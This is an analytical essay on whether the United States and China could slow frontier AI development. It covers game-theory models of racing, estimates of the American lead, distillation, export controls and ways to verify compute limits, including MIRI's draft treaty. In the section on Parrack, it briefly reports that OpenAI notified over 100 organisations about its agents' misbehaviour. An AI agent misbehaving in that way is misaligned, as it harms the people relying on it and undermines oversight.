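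They concede that room for a moratorium is limited now but think it is growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and shows little about how Beijing's view has changed. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Another author, Leonard Dung, has argued against racing elsewhere, so the paper is not independent of that work. These limitations don't affect the mathematics, but they are a reason for caution about the claim that the conditions for a moratorium are close.

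### How near the prize seems

Governments choose repeatedly between racing and restraint. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can generally cooperate if they expect the game to continue indefinitely, because each can punish a betrayal later. Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) weakens this threat, since its arrival ends the game.

In their model, each country chooses between accelerating and a baseline pace that gives more weight to reducing risk. Accelerating makes a country more likely to arrive first but harms both. The net temptation to accelerate is the expected gain from arriving first minus that harm. If it is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, they are in a trust dilemma.

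Before AGI arrives, both countries also earn something from ordinary AI products in each round. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, they may stick to the baseline pace if it pays better in the meantime. It has to pay better by only one-ninth of the net temptation if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but by the whole amount if the chance is 50%.

Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, which is when safety advocates most want it. It is also doubtful that the slower pace brings greater benefits in the meantime, given how much companies earn from releasing better models. A growing fear of disaster would make restraint easier. In another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks accumulating on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

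### Relative and absolute gains

So far, each country in the worked example has cared only about its own payoff, called its absolute gain. Governments may also care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with a rival. A country might turn down a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain more.

Suppose each country subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3, and racing alone is worth 0.9(1 − *p*). The threshold at which restraint is the best response to the other's restraint rises from *p* = 0.4 to two-thirds. If each subtracts the whole of the other's payoff, mutual restraint is worth nothing and racing alone is better at any *p* below 1.

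That last case is too extreme to describe a real government, since a country that cared only about its relative position would be indifferent to a disaster that destroyed both countries. But military rivals could plausibly have a moderate concern with relative gains. Enmity plays the same role in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

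Concern about relative gains also makes an agreement on AI hard to protect from unrelated quarrels. A crisis over Taiwan would not change the chance of losing control of AI, but it could make each government mind the other's success much more, and an agreement that had been in both countries' interests might no longer be.

Safety cooperation that only lowers *p* holds up better when governments care about relative position. If both countries race and each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 still raises each side's net result from 0.125 to 0.175. Warnings about an escaped system would remain worth exchanging unless the two governments cared about almost nothing but relative position.

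### Different estimates of the danger

Nobody knows *p*, and the two governments may estimate it differently. If an American official puts it at 0.5 and a Chinese official at 0.2, the Chinese official would rather race even if certain that America was holding back, because racing would yield 0.8 and holding back 0.6. An American who realises this should race too, since racing would then yield 0.25 and holding back 0.1. So the lower estimate effectively decides whether both sides race. Officials in both capitals seem to find the danger more remote than many scientists do.

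Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they list among their model's limits. Their conclusion also requires common knowledge, meaning that each government believes in the danger, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. A private briefing that frightened the US president would not be enough if Beijing still assumed he was unconcerned.

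Whether restraint is in each side's interest depends heavily on judgement, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument shows. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, which they argue might require being many steps ahead. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces a trust dilemma.

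They say, fairly, that only the order of the numbers matters, but someone who expected a decisive advantage could value racing alone at 6, above mutual restraint, and get a prisoner's dilemma again. They deduct the dangers of racing only when both countries race. A country racing alone could also lose control, so deducting them there too would have strengthened their case.

### Companies and third countries

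Every model except Armstrong and colleagues' has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that few countries have the computing power and talent to compete. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be worth less to both if someone else might race.

Suppose that *p* = 0.5 and that a third developer might race and win while the two countries hold back. If it won, each country would be left with second place and the risk of disaster, an outcome worth 0.1. Suppose also that either country could beat this outsider by racing. Mutual restraint is then stable only if the outsider's chance of winning is at most 20%. A higher *p* would raise this limit.

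Neither government builds most of its country's AI, so a government that promises restraint has to impose it on companies that are also racing one another, and adding teams raised the danger sharply in the 2013 model. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, Google was still releasing new ones. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians have their own incentives. An American president thinking about the next election might reject an agreement that served the country over ten years, even if the United States would have accepted it as a single rational player.

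### How sure each side has to be

A trust dilemma is a better situation than a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. At *p* = 0.5 in the worked example, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.1, compared with 0.25 if it also races. Holding back is worthwhile only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be holding back too. If second place were worth nothing instead of 0.2, it would need to be about 71% sure.

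The required confidence falls as the danger grows, from nearly 100% when *p* is just above 0.4 to 13% when *p* is 0.8. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without calculating the required confidence. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is just over 11% sure that its rival will.

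They infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect, and that rational states might need little enforcement because none would have a reason to cheat. This is right if the danger is as overwhelming as their payoffs imply. If the danger only slightly outweighs the prize, a few suspicious signs could end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

They also doubt that a public promise could provide the missing confidence, because the embarrassment of breaking it is trivial when a state thinks its survival is at stake. Checking doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets each country see early enough to respond whether the other has started to race. The time a country needs to respond depends on how quickly its rival could overtake it.

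## How long a country can slow down before it loses its lead

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while before its rival catches up. If the American lead is long enough, the United States could gain time for safety work without making an agreement with Beijing or trusting it. How much time depends on the length of the lead and whether China keeps up its speed while America slows.

### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

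In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of AI, and having democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He said these steps need not happen strictly in order. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he thought companies in democracies could slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

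He therefore wants to protect the lead as well as use it. He asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad. He also wants to prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

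In 2025 he had imagined a more comfortable US lead of about two years, and thought the country could use part of it to work on safety. He saw little hope of restraint without such a lead, and told the newsletter ChinaTalk that year that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing on.

By late 2026, the American lead was too short to provide the extra year or two he wanted for alignment work. In November, Freedom Bunker reports, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His measures for widening the lead would also take years, while the more capable group of agents he fears could appear within 6 to 12 months.

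### How long the lead is

The usual measure of the lead is the number of months between an American model first reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly, so the article adds two months to Epoch's estimate.

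Other estimates measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, puts the lead at about six months in its draft of an international agreement. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones. On past trends, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead if Chinese developers could not copy them. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The British AI Security Institute's comparison in July 2026 covered only cyber tasks.

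The lead also varies with the task. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, which suggest that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at about a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models keep their advantage on the hardest tasks. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where an AI system writes and tests software largely on its own. The same skill lets AI help build its successors and break into computers, so an average lead of seven months may overstate the lead in the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

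Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that "lead" means little until someone says what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the useful question is whether one side can do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack that the victim can't detect. He still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

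His objection is a good argument against treating a few months' lead on a leaderboard as military dominance. It is weaker if recursive self-improvement turns a small lead in AI research into a lead in most other things. He also finds it odd that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes it will remain an obedient tool of states.

### What a lead of six months buys

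Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps its present speed. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in twelve months, during which the Americans do six months' worth of work, so they again gain six months. The extra time gained before China catches up equals the length of the lead, whether the slowdown is gentle or sharp.

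Amodei wants 12 to 24 extra months. A six-month lead would provide only six of them, and the other 6 to 18 could come only from a wider lead or a Chinese commitment to slow down. Some estimates of the lead are longer, but none is as long as two years.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Short of one extra year | Short of two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | MIRI's draft agreement | 6 months | 18 months |
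| 7 months | Epoch AI's average, by public release | 5 months | 17 months |
| 9 months | The same, plus ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models | 3 months | 15 months |
| 6 to 12 months | Freedom Bunker's report of Amodei's November essay | 0 to 6 months | 12 to 18 months |
| 13 months | The Institute for Progress, from compute, if China could not copy | None | 11 months |

These figures assume that the United States is willing to use up its whole lead and end up level with China. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, a six-month lead would let it slow down by only three months. If every American developer had matched Anthropic's six-week delay, that would have used up a quarter of a six-month lead.

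Limits on compute seem at first to shorten a country's lead by less. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. The 16-fold advantage in the Institute for Progress's estimate is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, roughly a little over three months, American developers could halve the compute behind their frontier models and fall back by only about three months.

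But by the same calculation, halving the compute also delays dangerous capabilities by only about three months, which leaves little extra time for safety work. To delay them by a year, developers would have to cut their compute to about one-thirteenth of what it would have been, which would use up nearly all of the American advantage.

Anthropic thinks better policy could lengthen the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes the company's two scenarios for 2028. If Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and acts against distillation, Anthropic expects American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead. If it doesn't, Chinese developers come close to parity. The first scenario would cover Amodei's extra year, and perhaps the second. But Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, and its forecast assumes that all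 the policies work.

### Whether China would slow down too

How long the US can slow down before it loses its lead depends partly on whether Chinese progress relies on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and keeps up with less effort because there is less wind. They can train on the outputs of American models, wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data for much less, learn which techniques work from American publications, or steal secrets.

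The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 months without distillation, and that distillation shortens this lag by about 6.5 months. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure. ChinaTalk's author thinks followers gain more than this in total.

Suppose, as a simplification, that half of China's speed comes from following the United States. If the United States stopped, China would slow to half speed and take 12 months to close a six-month gap. In general, if a share *c* of the follower's speed depends on the leader's, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *c*) months after the leader stops. For a six-month lead to last two years, *c* would have to be three-quarters.

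That is probably too generous, because a follower can still copy what is already on the market. If American developers stopped training today, Chinese developers could keep learning from today's American models until they matched them, and only then would they have nothing left to copy. So their dependence on American models protects the United States much better from being overtaken than from being caught.

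The argument works best when American companies keep developing new models but release them later. If following American companies gains China about six months, and those companies hold back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers get new models to learn from about six months later and the gap hardly changes. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true American lead and might widen it, and that restrictions on compute or automated research would shrink the lead without eliminating it. But its author acknowledges that holding back releases isn't pacing, since capability still grows as fast inside the companies. Release delays therefore protect the lead better than the other restrictions but do less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

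There is good evidence that Chinese developers copy American models. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's disclosure in February that Chinese companies had about 16 million exchanges with its models, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. It also cites a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. The FBI and two other American agencies issued a joint warning about the practice in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

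It is less clear how much the copying matters. mtslive's *America First* argues that American companies could slow progress everywhere by coordinating among themselves, but it calls this speculation and calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Chan argues in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain China's progress. He points to original work that American researchers recognise and to the large number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences, though some work for American companies.

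Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip. Kumari cites Fortune's report that they have made part of the standard design for language models more efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or the earlier Kimi K2 gave China an efficiency advantage, and says advances in one country mostly spread to the other quickly. If so, China's efficiency gains do not remove its dependence, but American developers are also borrowing from China.

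New defences against distillation offer a partial test of whether Chinese developers depend on US models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If Chinese developers keep pace anyway, the case for dependence will look much weaker. The test is imperfect because resellers in China still offer access to Claude through overseas accounts, and hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the actions it takes. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in coding.

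Chinese developers are unlikely to slow down just to follow an American example. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slacked off or delayed a model's training, other companies would carry on anyway. In the same essay, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI and stays at DeepSeek partly for that reason. He is one researcher, but responses to the essay on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive.

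### Whether compute matters more than the lead

Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a few months' lead in research is the wrong thing to protect. By pacing, he means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put existing AI to use. He writes that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage is worth years.

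Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. It could then match the Chinese company's speed with under 30% of its compute and use much of the rest for safety and security. Even if China's AI became as capable as America's, America could run about nine times as many copies as China, which Parrack thinks would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

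He also thinks a company that went at a steadier pace and avoided accidents might progress as fast as one that sprinted. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. He may be right, but this is a reason for each company to be careful in its own interest, and it doesn't provide an extra year or two.

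Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could recover from a mistake. If American research were 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would gain nine-tenths of a month on China every month and could make up a six-month deficit in less than seven months. But the 1.9 applies only when both sides have equally capable AI. If China had pulled ahead and AI were doing most of the research, which is when losing the lead would matter most, China would also have better researchers, and the American advantage in numbers might not be enough.

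His figures also don't explain why American companies are only about seven months ahead if they are nearly twice as fast. The most likely explanation is copying. Parrack accepts that the lead is largely an illusion if China can close it by distilling or stealing models, and he supports pacing partly to give American companies time to improve their security.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

Companies can make their own restraint depend on a lead, as Anthropic did in 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models and took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no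 longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, counts this among the ways the company has retreated from its principles. His list, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of choices that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including a delay to its Mythos model and strict filters on biological questions. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices disadvantaged the company.

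The new condition is sensible in that a careful company stopping alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company adopted it, only a company with a clear lead would ever pause, and by Amodei's own account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The condition is least likely to lead to a pause when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

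The same problem arises between countries. If Beijing adopted Amodei's rule and slowed only as far as its lead allowed, it would not slow at all, because it has no lead. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, so a company may show more restraint than its policy requires, but a rival government would be unwise to count on that.

### Export controls as help and as hindrance

Supporters of export controls see them as the most direct way to gain time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate's foreign relations committee, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits the controls with protecting the American advantage in it. The company also warns that a neck-and-neck race would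 erode safety standards.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in international negotiations. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they recommend preparing for it, partly by developing technology for verifying compliance with agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

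The case against the controls is mainly about how China hears a request for restraint that comes with them. Chinese officials and state media answered Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Commerce Ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, and remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

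Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, President Trump rejected the call to slow down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. He said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing was therefore denouncing a proposal that the author's own president had rejected. But the chip controls were in place, and Trump's remark gave Chinese officials little reason to think that Washington wanted a longer lead for the sake of safety.

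The Global Times also gathered responses from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation yet openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Xiang is right that Amodei wants both things, and they are compatible, since a person can fear both an escaped AI system and a dominant China. But Amodei offers China very little in return for slowing down.

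That difficulty underlies Lizzi Lee's question about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier chips. Part of the answer is that modest measures such as warnings and shared tests could go ahead, since accepting them concedes nothing about chips. An agreement to slow down would be harder for China to accept, because the chip controls would hold it in second place while the agreement stopped it from catching up by other means. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind has the same reason to refuse a pause unless the leader offers it a share of the benefits.

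*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently second. Salib and Goldstein want Washington to be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal, or, as their subtitle puts it, to trade throttling for pacing. Washington can make that trade only if it is willing to give up throttling. In November Amodei still wanted to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". That would protect the lead, but if the controls stay whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything.

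*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that American efforts to slow China have impeded an international framework for AI safety. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound but thinks putting them first leaves less political room for an agreement. He would begin with what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats, though he notes that it did not examine political leaders.

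A wider lead might also be dangerous in itself, even if Americans regard it as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The critics' proposal to lift the controls has a weakness too, since it would shorten the lead, the only source of extra time that doesn't depend on Chinese consent. It makes sense only if China commits to slowing down in return and Washington can tell whether it is keeping that commitment.

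Amodei does not expect to reach such a commitment quickly. Kumari describes a range of possible agreements in his essay, from bans on particular dangerous uses of AI, to shared testing for acute risks, to a global standards body and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to achieve, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. In his view, any agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that a country that broke it would not gain an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on helping people make biological weapons could be limited enough, but an agreement that supplied the missing 6 to 18 months would need strong verification.

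## How each side could check the other's restraint

Even in a trust dilemma, a government needs to know that its rival is holding back too. To find out, it has to inspect the things its rival most wants to hide.

### Why inspection can cost more than it is worth

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman published an explanation of why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. As Gan (2026) summarizes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the transparency that would assure one country of another's compliance can also threaten the second country's security. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its word without leaving it dangerously weaker. If no inspection can do both, the two governments will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer the limits to an arms race.

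Countries hide their missiles to protect them from a surprise attack, but inspectors who count the missiles learn where they are. Cold War negotiators sometimes found a way around this problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them. The inspectors could not go inside, so they learned whether missiles were leaving but very little else.

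A data centre is probably the easiest AI asset to open in this way. A rival could use its location and number of chips to estimate roughly how fast its owner could train a model, but could not learn how the owner would train it, and the largest sites are hard to hide. However, a saboteur would want the same list of addresses as an inspector, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed threatening rival AI projects with sabotage. China would face a further risk, because an honest list would show which chips it had obtained despite US export controls, and Washington could use it to close the gaps in those controls.

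Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are far more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that in some of the situations where countries would need verification, weights and model designs would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Training methods are even harder to protect, because an inspector who understands one can remember it. Many of the most promising checks therefore examine hardware rather than code.

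### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state that physically controls its own chips and can spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors. Many verification ideas that would work against a company would fail against such a state.

The simplest check is to count chips. Each country declares its data centres and lists the chips in them, and inspectors confirm a random sample by serial number and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already in use are harder, because nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 leading chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find.

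Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity. If a state extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this.

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still not know what they are used for. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, whereas a finished model answering questions in text can run on a small group of chips that sends out little more than the text. Inspectors could therefore insist on fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and slow connections between groups. They could check the cables and cameras without reading any code. But the limit would hinder legitimate work with images and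 video, and it would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

Measuring a data centre's electricity use is less intrusive but easier to fool. A state could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, a loss it could easily tolerate. Inspectors could make the check harder to fool if they were allowed to read the code briefly, record the pattern of electricity use while the chips did approved work, and later check only that the pattern had not changed.

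Records of training runs would reveal more. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and settings. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same result, working in a data centre that both countries trusted and that would report only whether the record was true. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call building one a tall order. The check would in theory give away no secrets, but it would gather a country's most valuable ones in one building.

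The operator would then have to show that too little computing time was left for a forbidden run. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors account for 90% of their time over a 30-day month, 720,000 chip-hours are left. That might be too few for a banned run at one site but enough across ten. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that officially took 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 times as many. A cheat could claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else.

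None of these methods would detect a few researchers working on a better algorithm. Interviews and whistleblowers might, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. But their effectiveness would probably differ more between the two countries than that of chip counts. An American engineer can report a secret project to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who reported one would be taking a much greater risk, so American officials would have reason to be less reassured by a lack of reports from China.

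Intelligence agencies can monitor the other side's AI work without its permission. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, though they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Agencies can also analyse power grids, track the few thousand people with the necessary skills and break into computer networks. Hacking creates a problem, because a hacker who gets in to check on a model may also be able to steal it.

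| Check | What it detects | What it exposes | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | Chips that disappear or move | Location and amount of compute | Within a year, if inspectors can get in |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that move | Rough location | 2 to 4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Large training runs | Layout of the network | Within a year |
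| Power readings compared with approved work | Unexpected changes in use | Some code, briefly | Within 2 years |
| Repeating parts of recorded training runs | False records | Potentially weights, data and methods | 1 to 5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Whatever the person knows | Now |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites and unusual activity | Whatever the country fails to hide | Now |

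The times are rough estimates from 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress towards chips secure enough to monitor themselves, and still expected them to take two to five years. The methods that could work soonest mostly need people inside the other country's buildings, and methods that don't need this access are years away.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty to show what a verified halt could look like. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which Scher's team thinks could take decades.

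The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Developers may not use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², they need no permission.

The ban would cover models of a size that had already been trained. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

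Within 120 days, countries would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main limit.

The draft also restricts research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Countries would have to stop work on better general training methods, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Training runs that need approval could use only methods on an agreed list, so developers would have fewer secrets for the inspections to reveal.

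A technical body would run the system under a council whose only initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. The check would therefore be weakest against the two countries that matter most, although a refusal would itself be suspicious and both countries would keep their own intelligence operations.

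Enforcement begins with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on exports to countries outside the agreement, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The council might also be able to switch chips off remotely once the technology exists. Gathering the chips in a few places would make them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues see as an advantage because it would deter cheating. But if Coe and Vaynman's argument is right, a government would refuse to accept that vulnerability.

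Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead, and that it could expose sensitive information, would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and might help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course carries more of that last risk. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not simply sign as a state, so they suggest copying the arrangement under which it already accepts nuclear inspections. They would begin with small steps to build confidence.

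Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. That is harder to believe a year later. The draft mostly controls the training of new models rather than the use of existing ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. Anthropic says its models now write most of its new code. An agreement signed today would probably also have to check what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be considerably harder.

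### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a verified pause could last if each country must be able to respond in time when the other cheats.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the follower's own speed is *a*, the gap is *G* and the monthly share is *δ*, then after the leader stops, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan uses both estimates, which together imply that the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from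 the leader as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slower research.

Suppose both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research could go twice as fast after a year. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but it would need only 8.6 months if it started a year in and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though neither country's models had improved during the pause.

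Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, where *q* is the chance of discovery in time. This falls to 2.5, the payoff when both pause, at a *q* of about 32%, so inspection could make cheating unattractive even if it failed to catch most cheating in time.

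Inspections do have to become more intensive as the time available shrinks. In Gan's example, the inspections needed to keep *q* at 32% cost each country about 10.3 divided by the months available. That is 0.86 at the start, well below the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing instead of racing. The cost reaches 1.5 when only 6.9 months are available, 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, both countries would rather race than pause and pay for the inspections.

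| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | Never worth starting |
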